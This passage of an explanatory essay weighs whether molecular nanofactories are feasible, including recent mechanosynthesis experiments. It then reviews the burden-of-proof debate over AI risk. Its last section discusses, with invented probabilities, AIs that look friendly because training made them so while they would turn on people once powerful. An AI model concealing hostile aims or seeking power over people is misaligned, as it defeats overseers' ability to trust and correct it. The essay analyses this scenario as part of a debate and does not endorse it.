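Here σ is the typical displacement of the tip in one direction, k_B T is the thermal energy (about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), and k is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. If a placement fails only when the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off, this arm would fail less than once in a million attempts. At 25 newtons per metre, it would fail less than once in a trillion. At 0.1 newtons per metre, it would fail more than half the time. Heat therefore doesn't rule out the machines, as long as their parts can be made stiff enough.

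Small machines can also work very fast. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many strokes per second. On this basis, *Nanosystems* claims that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, that a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and that factories could double in number just as quickly. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists these claims.

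Drexler's assembler arm has about four million atoms, so at one atom per operation, it would place as many atoms as it contains in four seconds. Arms a thousand times slower would still meet the deadline in those last claims, although the rest of the factory also takes time to build and the chemical reactions would have to work.

One of Drexler's designs is a planetary gear a few nanometres wide, made of about 3,500 atoms. In a planetary gear, like those in car gearboxes, small wheels roll between a central wheel and an outer ring, turning a fast rotation into a slower, stronger one. The design gives the position of every atom, so a chemist can use a computer to check whether the parts would hold together and turn, but this doesn't show how to put the atoms in place.

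### An artificial red blood cell

Drexler's collaborator Robert Freitas (2000) used similar methods to design an artificial red blood cell, the "respirocyte". It is a hollow diamond-like sphere, a thousandth of a millimetre across, that stores gas at up to 1,000 atmospheres. Pumps powered by glucose from the blood move the gas in and out, and a tiny computer reads its sensors. Freitas calculates that respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of natural red cells. About nine millilitres of them would therefore deliver as much oxygen as the two litres or so of red cells in an adult's blood.

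Bursting is not the main problem with the design, because diamond is very strong. A cautious working limit for the stress in such a material is about 100,000 atmospheres, a hundred times the pressure of the gas. The safety margin is less than a hundredfold because the stress in a thin wall is greater than the pressure inside it. For a sphere of radius r with a wall of thickness t, holding gas at pressure p, the stress is about pr/2t. With a radius of 500 nanometres, the stress would reach the limit in a wall 2.5 nanometres thick and a quarter of the limit in a wall 10 nanometres thick.

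Making one is much harder. Each sphere has 18 billion structural atoms. A machine that misplaced one atom in a billion would leave 18 mistakes in each sphere on average, and some of them might jam a pump. A single arm placing a million atoms a second would take five hours to make one respirocyte, and nearly ten billion years to make nine millilitres of them. These proposals therefore need enormous numbers of arms, and usually include machines that make more machines.

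The figure of 236 also doesn't show what trillions of diamond particles would do to a patient. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, from a group Freitas co-founded, says that researchers have done only preliminary analyses of the safety of such devices in the body.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these designs was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Reading *Engines of Creation* had led him into nanotechnology. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon people would see Drexler's robots and replied, "The simple answer is never."

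Smalley had two main objections. When two molecules react, the atoms around the reaction site all affect each other, so he thought a robot would have to control five to fifteen of them at once. The site is only about a nanometre wide, and the robot's fingers are made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the atom being moved would bond to the finger, so the robot couldn't release it in the right place.

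Drexler replied in an open letter, which Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, along with three further letters between the two men. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to each other without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together without a finger for every atom.

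Freitas and Merkle give a fuller answer in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Many reactions involve just two molecules, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. If even one tool is too fat, ordinary chemistry can make parts of 10 to 100 atoms, which a machine can then join. They also point out that if sticky fingers are a problem for some reactions, it doesn't follow that they are a problem for all. A tool can release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Similarly, in the ribosome, the growing protein breaks its old bond as it forms a new one.

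Ribosomes are a convincing answer to the claim that controlled assembly is impossible, because they do it all the time, but they are weaker support for diamond machines. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where a nanoscale robot would get its enzymes, how it would notice a damaged one, and what it could build with them. He said enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. A robot that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

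Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as water and random motion do in a cell, but would keep them apart until the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together makes them react no more reliably than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He wrote that they would usually react in the wrong way, and he expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

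Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too strong. Chemists carry out many precise reactions in other liquids, and factories grow silicon and diamond from gases. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. But growing a diamond from hot gas is very different from adding each atom in a chosen place, so Smalley was right to ask for a list of reactions.

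In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished calculating a set of 65 reaction sequences, using nine tools, for making diamond, graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and the tools themselves. The collaboration also checked for plausible side reactions. If most of these reactions work, Smalley was too pessimistic. But the calculations use density functional theory, and the previous section described how large its errors can be. Only experiments can show how many of the 65 sequences would work.

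### What the reviewers concluded

Congress asked for an official opinion, and a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, gave one in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that self-assembling molecules could already form materials and simple devices. Complex products are harder because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, and every extra part is another chance for an error.

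The committee then said that factories like Drexler's would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It identified no mistake in the physics, and said that the arguments use accepted scientific knowledge. But the tools don't exist, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't explain how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the efficiency of such systems. It wanted money to go to researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

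The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to studies of "space elevators", cables reaching from the ground into space. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee had no way to tell which of the two Drexler's factories would resemble.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that only two pages of the society's report deal with the subject, that they cite very little, and that they seem to be about the tiny free-roaming assemblers of Drexler's first book rather than the factories he proposed later.

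For its overview, GiveWell talked to Drexler, his co-author Chris Phoenix, and three other scientists. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing could work. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who has studied the idea experimentally, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones doubted that engineers could follow Drexler's preferred route from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones. None of the five suggested that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter. GiveWell spent only limited time on the subject and didn't judge the technical arguments itself.

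Rintamaki's more recent *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) is more favorable. It finds that the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting", even if the machines might be slower or weaker than Drexler claims. Rintamaki also says that the assembler arm isn't well understood and that only a handful of relevant experiments exist, and he will doubt the step from tiny arms to large products until he sees it happen. His review covers the first five chapters of *Nanosystems*, including those on molecular motion and jitter. It leaves for later the chapters on errors, mechanosynthesis and complete factories, which contain the claims Smalley disputed.

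### Limits that bacteria share

*Engines of Creation* raised the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. Critics reply that such machines, like bacteria, would be limited by their need for energy and materials and their need to get rid of heat.

Energy is the first limit on what molecular machines could make. Burning a kilogram of diamond releases about 33 million joules, so making a kilogram from carbon dioxide takes at least that much, whatever the machine's design. Sunlight supplies about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Machines that used a fifth of it could make about 100 grams of diamond per square metre a day. The fastest-growing crops produce around 50 grams of dry plant matter per square metre on their best days. Once the machines covered the ground, extra copies would only shade each other, so total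 output would stop rising.

A single machine in full sun could outpace life by a larger margin. A solid diamond cube one micrometre wide that used a fifth of the light falling on it would collect enough energy for a copy in about ten minutes. The fastest algae take about two hours to double, and bacteria with plenty of food take 20 minutes. So sunlight would provide enough energy for such a machine to multiply faster than algae, at least until it ran into other limits.

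A shortage of carbon might limit self-replicating machines. Air contains so little carbon dioxide that making a kilogram of diamond would take all the carbon in nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air. Machines that needed scarce metals would be more limited, since even iron is scarce enough to hold back algae in large parts of the ocean. Rintamaki summarises a paper in which Freitas argued that grey goo is possible but would give off so much heat that people could easily detect and stop it.

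Some critics go further and say that a machine able to survive outdoors would have to become much like a cell. Without liquid inside it, its parts would stick together. If it kept a vacuum inside, gas would leak in whenever it took in materials. The carbon fragments that could build diamond are also reactive enough to wreck any enzymes nearby. These are serious problems for a single machine that does everything, but a designer could divide the work, using modified cells to multiply and dry machines to make things that cells can't.

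Drexler has moved away from free-roaming machines too. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* describes how he and Phoenix came to prefer desktop factories. The Nanofactory Collaboration's version would run on electricity and simple hydrocarbons such as propane, so it wouldn't have to gather sunlight or filter the air. If it wasted the energy of one carbon bond for every atom it placed, making a kilogram of product in 10,000 seconds would release about three kilowatts of heat, as much as an electric kettle. If it wasted a hundred times as much, it would need industrial cooling.

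A self-copying machine with the same limits as bacteria could still be dangerous, as bacteria can be, but those limits make it less likely that such machines could consume the planet in hours. Drexler told GiveWell that grey goo couldn't arise by accident and would have to be designed. He and Phoenix consider it possible in principle, but they worry more about what people would do with the factories, such as mass-producing weapons.

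### Who thinks what

The strongest objection is that these machines would break the laws of physics. Smalley came closest to saying so in 2001, when he called both finger problems fundamental. By 2003 he was mainly arguing that very few of the reactions would work, which is a question for experiments. According to Freitas and Merkle, earlier critics thought that heat or quantum effects made all molecular machines impossible, and their case weakened when people pointed to the ones in cells. Freitas and Merkle say that an impossibility proof would have to rule out every design. A law of physics could do that at once, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines, but nobody has found one that rules out mechanosynthesis.

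Others think physics permits the machines but people may never manage to build them, at least in the form Drexler describes. Jones is the best-known example, and Moriarty holds a milder version because he accepts a limited range of materials. The National Research Council's committee left the question open and reported that most scientists and engineers working at this scale thought it too early to predict what such systems could eventually do.

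Drexler, Phoenix, Freitas and Merkle believe that enough work would produce molecular assemblers and nanofactories. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree, provided that a superintelligence does the work. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that simple self-copying machines had taken 45 years to go from manual to automatic, and assumed that microscopic ones would take as long. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that ten years might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Both periods have passed without a nanofactory. The investment never came, so supporters can still blame a lack of money, while Jones blames the difficulty of the science.

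## Molecular nanotechnology: what laboratories have achieved

Freitas and his collaborator Ralph Merkle wanted to go beyond calculations, so in 2000 they and a few colleagues began the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to design and eventually build a working nanofactory from diamond-like materials. They planned to start with mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. They would then build complex structures under computer control, get huge numbers of tools working at once, and use those tools to build a factory. They hoped to have everything except the factory ready by 2023, and nanofactories on sale by 2030.

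### Two simulations of the same tool

Researchers first needed a tool that could place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The design they studied most, from 2002, was a cage-shaped molecule with two germanium atoms that held the carbon pair. Nothing this small can grip and release a load as a hand does. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compares the process to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand off.

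However, the tool may pull the carbon pair back off the diamond as it withdraws. In one of the Collaboration's simulations, attaching the pair to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts of energy (breaking a chemical bond typically takes a few electronvolts). Withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair behind then took about 5, while pulling the pair off again took less, so the pair tended to leave with the tool. The germanium tool failed to leave the pair on the diamond in four of five runs, and a similar tool with silicon atoms failed every time. The calculations also suggested that two tools would fuse if their carbon pairs touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory full of them.

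In a later simulation, reported in Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the germanium tool did place the pair successfully, both at room temperature and at about −193 °C. titotal found it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force. The result is possible, because when you pull on a chain of bonds, the first to break isn't always the one that leads to the lowest energy. Since the simulations gave opposite results for the same tool, it had to be tested in an experiment.

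### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, ran the only team in the Collaboration that did experiments. He had started as a critic. Soft Machines published 56 pages of his correspondence with Chris Phoenix. It ended with a statement that Moriarty and Freitas would continue their own discussions as collaborators instead of debating. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Moriarty complained at a public debate in 2005 that nobody had managed even the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million to try mechanosynthesis on diamond.

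Theorists had spent years comparing tools for use on diamond surfaces, but Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty told titotal that the surface was extremely hard to work with, and apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged its atoms. Without an image, an experimenter can't tell whether the carbon has landed in the right place, or landed at all.

The team turned to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch by pushing atoms from one position to another with a microscope probe. This showed that a probe could move chosen atoms by force alone, but the team didn't add anything to the surface.

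Other laboratories had more success with different methods. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms across a metal surface. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere when they change the acidity of the surrounding liquid. They have also made "nanocars" with molecular wheels, which travel at up to 300 nanometres an hour and would take about eight years to cross a finger. Biologists can fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. titotal thought DNA was the most promising route. None of these methods builds strong, rigid objects to order, as Drexler's factories would.

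In 2023 titotal found hardly any papers on diamond mechanosynthesis from the previous ten years, and judged the field "fairly dead". The researchers had never placed even a single carbon pair on diamond, which would have been only the first step. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it was possible at all, and that nanofactories probably wouldn't use diamond-like materials. titotal also suggested that the Collaboration might have achieved more if its theorists had studied silicon as well.

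### The banknote company

The work continued after publications had nearly stopped. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, and the firm became CBN Nano Technologies, according to Damian Allis, a chemist who had joined it in 2008. He gives this history in his author's biography on the *Free Astronomy Magazine* page (2026) of his blog, Somewhereville. CBN owns the Canadian patent *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, which covers some of the methods of Freitas, Merkle and colleagues.

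According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, a banknote printer hoped to use atomic precision to put features into banknotes and passports that only a very specialised microscope could detect, which would make them much harder to forge. The Canadian government invested $40 million, and the company planned to spend $212 million altogether, compared with about $3 million for Moriarty's earlier grant.

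In August 2025, Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) announced the company's first preprint (a paper released before peer review) on the molecules it meant to use as tools. More preprints followed in December 2025 and in May and June 2026.

### Turning the microscope around

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons jump the gap, and the resulting current changes so steeply with distance that the needle can trace individual atoms. Researchers can also push atoms around with the needle, but it is an unreliable chemical tool because they seldom know exactly how the atoms at its point are arranged, and touching the surface can rearrange those atoms.

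Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the two sides. They made the moving probe flat and put the sharp points on the surface below it. The points are identical molecules that the company's chemists designed, so the researchers know what is on both sides of the gap. To place a pair of carbon atoms, they go through these steps:

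1. They etch a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall and heat it to 1,200 °C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top, tens of nanometres wide. They coat it with hydrogen so that it won't react yet. This terrace is where they will build.
2. They scatter tool molecules over another piece of silicon. Each molecule has a rigid cage that stands on three legs. On top is a germanium atom, then two carbon atoms, then an iodine atom that keeps the carbon from reacting.
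3. They turn the terrace to face the molecules and scan it across them. Each upright molecule acts like a needle and gives an image of the terrace above it.
4. They choose a site and knock two hydrogen atoms off it with pulses of voltage, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
5. They move the tool away from the site and raise the voltage until the iodine comes off. The carbon is now highly reactive.
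6. They line up the carbon with the site, turn the voltage off, and bring the two sides together. They pull back, take an image, and try again 50 trillionths of a metre closer, until the image changes.
7. When the carbon gets close enough, it bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the sides separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
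8. They move the terrace over a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

The voltage is off at the critical moment, so the movement must cause the reaction. Barrera and colleagues calculated how this works for a simpler operation, in which the tool takes a hydrogen atom from the terrace. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place. Chemists might heat a material to get atoms over such a barrier, but here the barrier shrinks and then disappears as the tool and terrace approach each other, so the hydrogen crosses even at 4.4 K (about −269 °C). The hydrogen crossed in 27 of 28 trials.

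This was close to what Moriarty had asked for in 2005, but on silicon. Scientists had been removing hydrogen from silicon with electric current since the 1990s, so the new part was using a known tool and movement alone.

### Placing carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon pairs at chosen sites and could add a second pair to one already there, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The table shows how often each step worked when they built two such chains side by side. The last column gives the range in which the true success rate probably lies.

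| Step | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to match | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. Cowie and colleagues also placed nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. Carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

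Of 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine, the tool took a hydrogen atom from nearby instead of depositing its carbon. Eleven were unexplained one-off results. The other four seem to have produced the same wrong structure, which appeared only in the last step, when the tool or its carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring chain. Crowding could become a bigger problem as structures grow.

In the experiments, the carbon usually stayed on the silicon surface instead of coming away with the tool's germanium, which answered the old question of where it would go, at least for silicon. Bond energies alone don't explain this result, because the calculated strengths, 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.14 for the carbon–silicon bond, slightly favored the carbon leaving with the tool.

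The tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reported using the same tool on silicon with no hydrogen coating. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because of these failures, the researchers could make planned structures of only about five steps. The high success rates in the table therefore depended on the hydrogen coating and the prepared sites as well as on the tool.

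Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, expecting the stronger bond to hold while the silicon came loose. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and 100 of 100 at 77 K (about −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen). They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. They attribute the tool's success to the change of a single atom, but they had also shortened the molecule's legs, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, though the result was in the direction they had calculated.

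### How errors add up

A 93% success rate is excellent for a new chemical technique but far too low for building a machine, which takes many steps. If each step works with probability p and one failure ruins the product, the chance that all n steps work is pⁿ. At 93% per step, 100 steps would all succeed about 7 times in 10,000.

The table shows how quickly the chance falls. Nine steps would make the X. Drexler's planetary gear has about 3,500 atoms, so placing them two at a time would take 1,750 steps, if a single kind of step could place them all.

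| Success rate per step | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1,750 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93% | 52% | 0.07% | practically zero |
| 99% | 91% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 84% |

Even the perfect record for removing silicon doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2%, because a tool that failed that often could still succeed 163 times in a row by luck. At a 2% failure rate, 100 steps would all succeed only 13% of the time.

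Correcting mistakes would greatly improve the odds. If the researchers could notice and undo every failure, 100 steps at 93% would take about 108 attempts and always succeed. If they could undo nine failures in ten, 100 steps would succeed about 47% of the time. The researchers already check for failures by taking an image after every attempt, but undoing them is harder. Blue and colleagues once found that an operation had left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they removed it with another tool. To build large carbon structures, someone would need equally reliable ways to remove misplaced carbon.

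### How far this is from a nanofactory

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists unsolved problems in four categories, and the longest part of the list is about mechanosynthesis on diamond. CBN has made progress on a similar problem with silicon, which has the same crystal structure as diamond but is much easier to image. These results don't test the 65 reaction sequences the Collaboration calculated for building with diamond, and the longest carbon chain so far has four atoms.

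The equipment also works on one site at a time, and each tool molecule can deliver only the pair of carbon atoms it came with. If every transfer took ten minutes (a guess), placing the four million atoms of Drexler's assembler arm two at a time would take 38 years. Drexler imagined arms that carry out a million operations a second. Carbon placement has so far needed a temperature of 4 K and an extremely good vacuum. A factory could keep its machinery cold and in a vacuum, as chip factories do with vacuum chambers, but a machine that had to survive outdoors couldn't. The microscope also can't copy itself, since it can't make any of its own parts.

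All of those authors list CBN as their affiliation. Blue and colleagues declare that they have a financial interest and have filed patents. They treat the underlying data as the company's intellectual property, though academics can ask for some of it. As of early October 2026, neither of that year's two main preprints seems to have appeared in a journal, and no outside laboratory seems to have repeated the experiments.

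The researchers identify each structure by comparing its image with a simulated one, so outsiders would want to check that the carbon is really there. In July 2026 the company released another preprint, describing how its researchers put acetylene and ethylene, two gases made of carbon and hydrogen, on bare silicon and stripped off the hydrogen with electrons. This produced carbon pairs in the same arrangements. That makes a mistaken identification less likely, but the same company did both sets of experiments.

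Few outsiders have commented. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, covered the carbon results for the technology site Hackaday. The most detailed assessment is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for people interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. These readers have reason to hope for molecular repair machines, but Biostasis says the experiments are a long way from a molecular assembler. It asks whether anyone can reload the tools, transfer other elements, run many operations at once and replicate the work independently.

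### What this does to each side's case

Allis says that the company has resolved a "feasibility debate" more than three decades old. If the results hold up, it has answered one important part of that debate by showing that a tool can carry carbon to a chosen place, form a strong bond there and let go, which Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection suggested would be impossible. Anyone who still thinks that mechanosynthesis can't work at all has to explain these results. But critics such as Moriarty, who expected it to work with a limited range of materials, can accept them easily, because the reactions demonstrated so far include only one kind of carbon transfer and a few kinds of removal.

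titotal's forecast looks too gloomy about the first step. In 2023 the pace of research seemed close to zero because a private company was publishing so little of it. The suggestion about silicon, on the other hand, turned out well. The 60-year estimate was for the whole technology, so placing a few carbon atoms can't refute it, though it is a good reason to expect a somewhat shorter wait.

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology can argue that their small field progressed rapidly once it had money. But 24 years passed between the design of the first tool for placing carbon and a preprint showing that a related tool works, on a different material, and the supporters' plan to sell nanofactories by 2030 now looks hopeless.

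The history also suggests that a superintelligence could make some progress by thinking but might still need experiments. The idea of the inverted microscope didn't depend on any new law of physics, and a better mind might have had it decades ago. Calculations also helped the chemists choose a better tool for removing silicon. But the theorists failed to foresee how hard diamond would be to image, and bond energies were a poor guide to where the carbon would end up, so researchers had to run hundreds of trials to find out.

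AI doesn't seem to have had a significant part in this. Blue and colleagues say that they used Microsoft Copilot to simulate reviewers' comments on their drafts, and that no AI wrote the text or drew the figures. They mention machine learning as a possible way to classify their images. But AI may soon do more of this kind of work. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. A similar system could perhaps run CBN's cycle of imaging, aligning and checking day and night, but chemists would still need to find many more reactions that work.

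## Who must prove what, and whether the warning depends on nanotechnology

Nobody has built a nanofactory or shown that one is impossible. People still have to decide what to think about AI, and they often argue about who has to prove what. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts an extraordinary disaster needs extraordinary evidence. Believers reply that a company building something dangerous should have to show that it is safe. Many of them add that nanotechnology was only an example, so the warning does not depend on it.

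### Continuity as the default

The sceptics' starting point takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and accept that it may transform society as those inventions did. But they reject treating AI as a kind of separate species that might become superintelligent. They mean this as a description of today's AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

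History partly supports them. Factories had electric motors in the 1880s but took about forty years to get most of the benefit, because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to notice and fix problems.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with earlier technology. Europeans took centuries to spread across North America, yet the result was a break with the past for the people who already lived there. The reply's logic is right, though slow change would still give people more chances to respond.

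Narayanan and Kapoor seem to know that their starting point won't persuade people who don't share it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They were also puzzled that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. One product shouldn't change anyone's mind about the next few decades. By the same reasoning, an impressive product shouldn't change it much either. In June 2026 they were still describing AI as transformative but normal.

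In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats whether artificial intelligence is normal as the fundamental question of the debate. What counts as normal depends on the period used for comparison. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, so a sudden jump in growth would be abnormal. But growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years, so two more centuries at the same rate would also be abnormal.

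### Turning "too wild" into a number

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out how heavy the burden of proof is. He thinks that people who call a claim too wild usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. Someone who says their start-up will be the next Google may have good arguments, but hardly any of the perhaps millions of start-ups become Google. That comparison gives the claim a low starting probability, which the arguments have to overcome.

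For AI, he considers several comparisons. One comes from a report that estimates the odds of success using only how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. It adapts an old puzzle about how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. In the simplest version, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). Counting each year from 1956 to 2021 as a failed attempt gives 15/81, or about 19%, for success by 2036. That is too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year. The report starts from lower odds and arrives at 8%.

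A comparison with other centuries counts much more heavily against Karnofsky, who put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15–30%. There have been at least 500 human centuries, and there may be millions more, so any one of them is unlikely to be the most important. He replies that this century is plainly unusual, since the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If there is a 10% chance that humanity founds a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation during the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important.

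The table shows how strong the evidence must be to get from each starting probability to Karnofsky's estimate. The last column shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate in 2021 | Strength of evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that can automate science by 2036 | 8% | over 10% | over 1.3 |
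| The same by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| The same by 2100 | 20% | about 67% | about 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15–30% | about 180–430 |

So the claim that AI will automate science this century doesn't require extraordinary evidence, although the claim that this is the century on which everything depends requires very strong evidence. People who say "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" may be thinking of the claim in the last row while arguing against someone who is defending a claim in another row.

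These starting points aren't neutral facts. Three of the four analyses that Karnofsky relies on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, and he concedes that steady economic growth makes him doubt the earliest dates. None of the comparisons covers molecular nanotechnology or an AI takeover, so a low burden of proof for the claim that AI will do science doesn't extend to claims about either.

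Karnofsky's second argument is for people who dislike any extraordinary forecast. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021), he says that the strangeness of believing we live at a special time was probably the main reason he doubted all this for years. But even if humanity spreads through the galaxy in 100,000 years instead of this century, people alive today would still be among the first tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives. Anyone who thinks it will never happen has to explain what will stop it for billions of years. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the argument, mentions some caveats, such as the possibility that we might be living in a computer simulation, though that is hardly less strange.

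This is a good answer to someone who thinks the distant future must be ordinary, but a weak one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept that something astonishing will happen within 100,000 years and still expect the next fifty years to be fairly normal.

### A theory that nothing could disprove

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to how believers argue. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is full of parables and has almost no data. It compares the book's method to theology, because the book reasons at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist and concludes that the end of the world is near. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

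They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker AIs, so that people can test it now. This seems fair. The physicists at Los Alamos couldn't test whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, but other experiments had tested the nuclear physics they used in the calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Generosity or a plan to poison everyone would each explain the cookies, but nobody suspects poison without a specific reason.

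The two sides disagree about how suspicious we should be of an AI before we see how it behaves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that today's training methods produce AIs that would turn on us once they were powerful, and that such an AI would seem friendly today 90% of the time, while a harmless one would seem friendly 99% of the time. Seeing a friendly AI then lowers your suspicion from 20% to about 18.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this is a small change. But nobody would start with a 20% suspicion that a colleague is a poisoner, because we know a lot about colleagues and very few of them are poisoners. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of AI, so its friendliness has little suspicion to remove.

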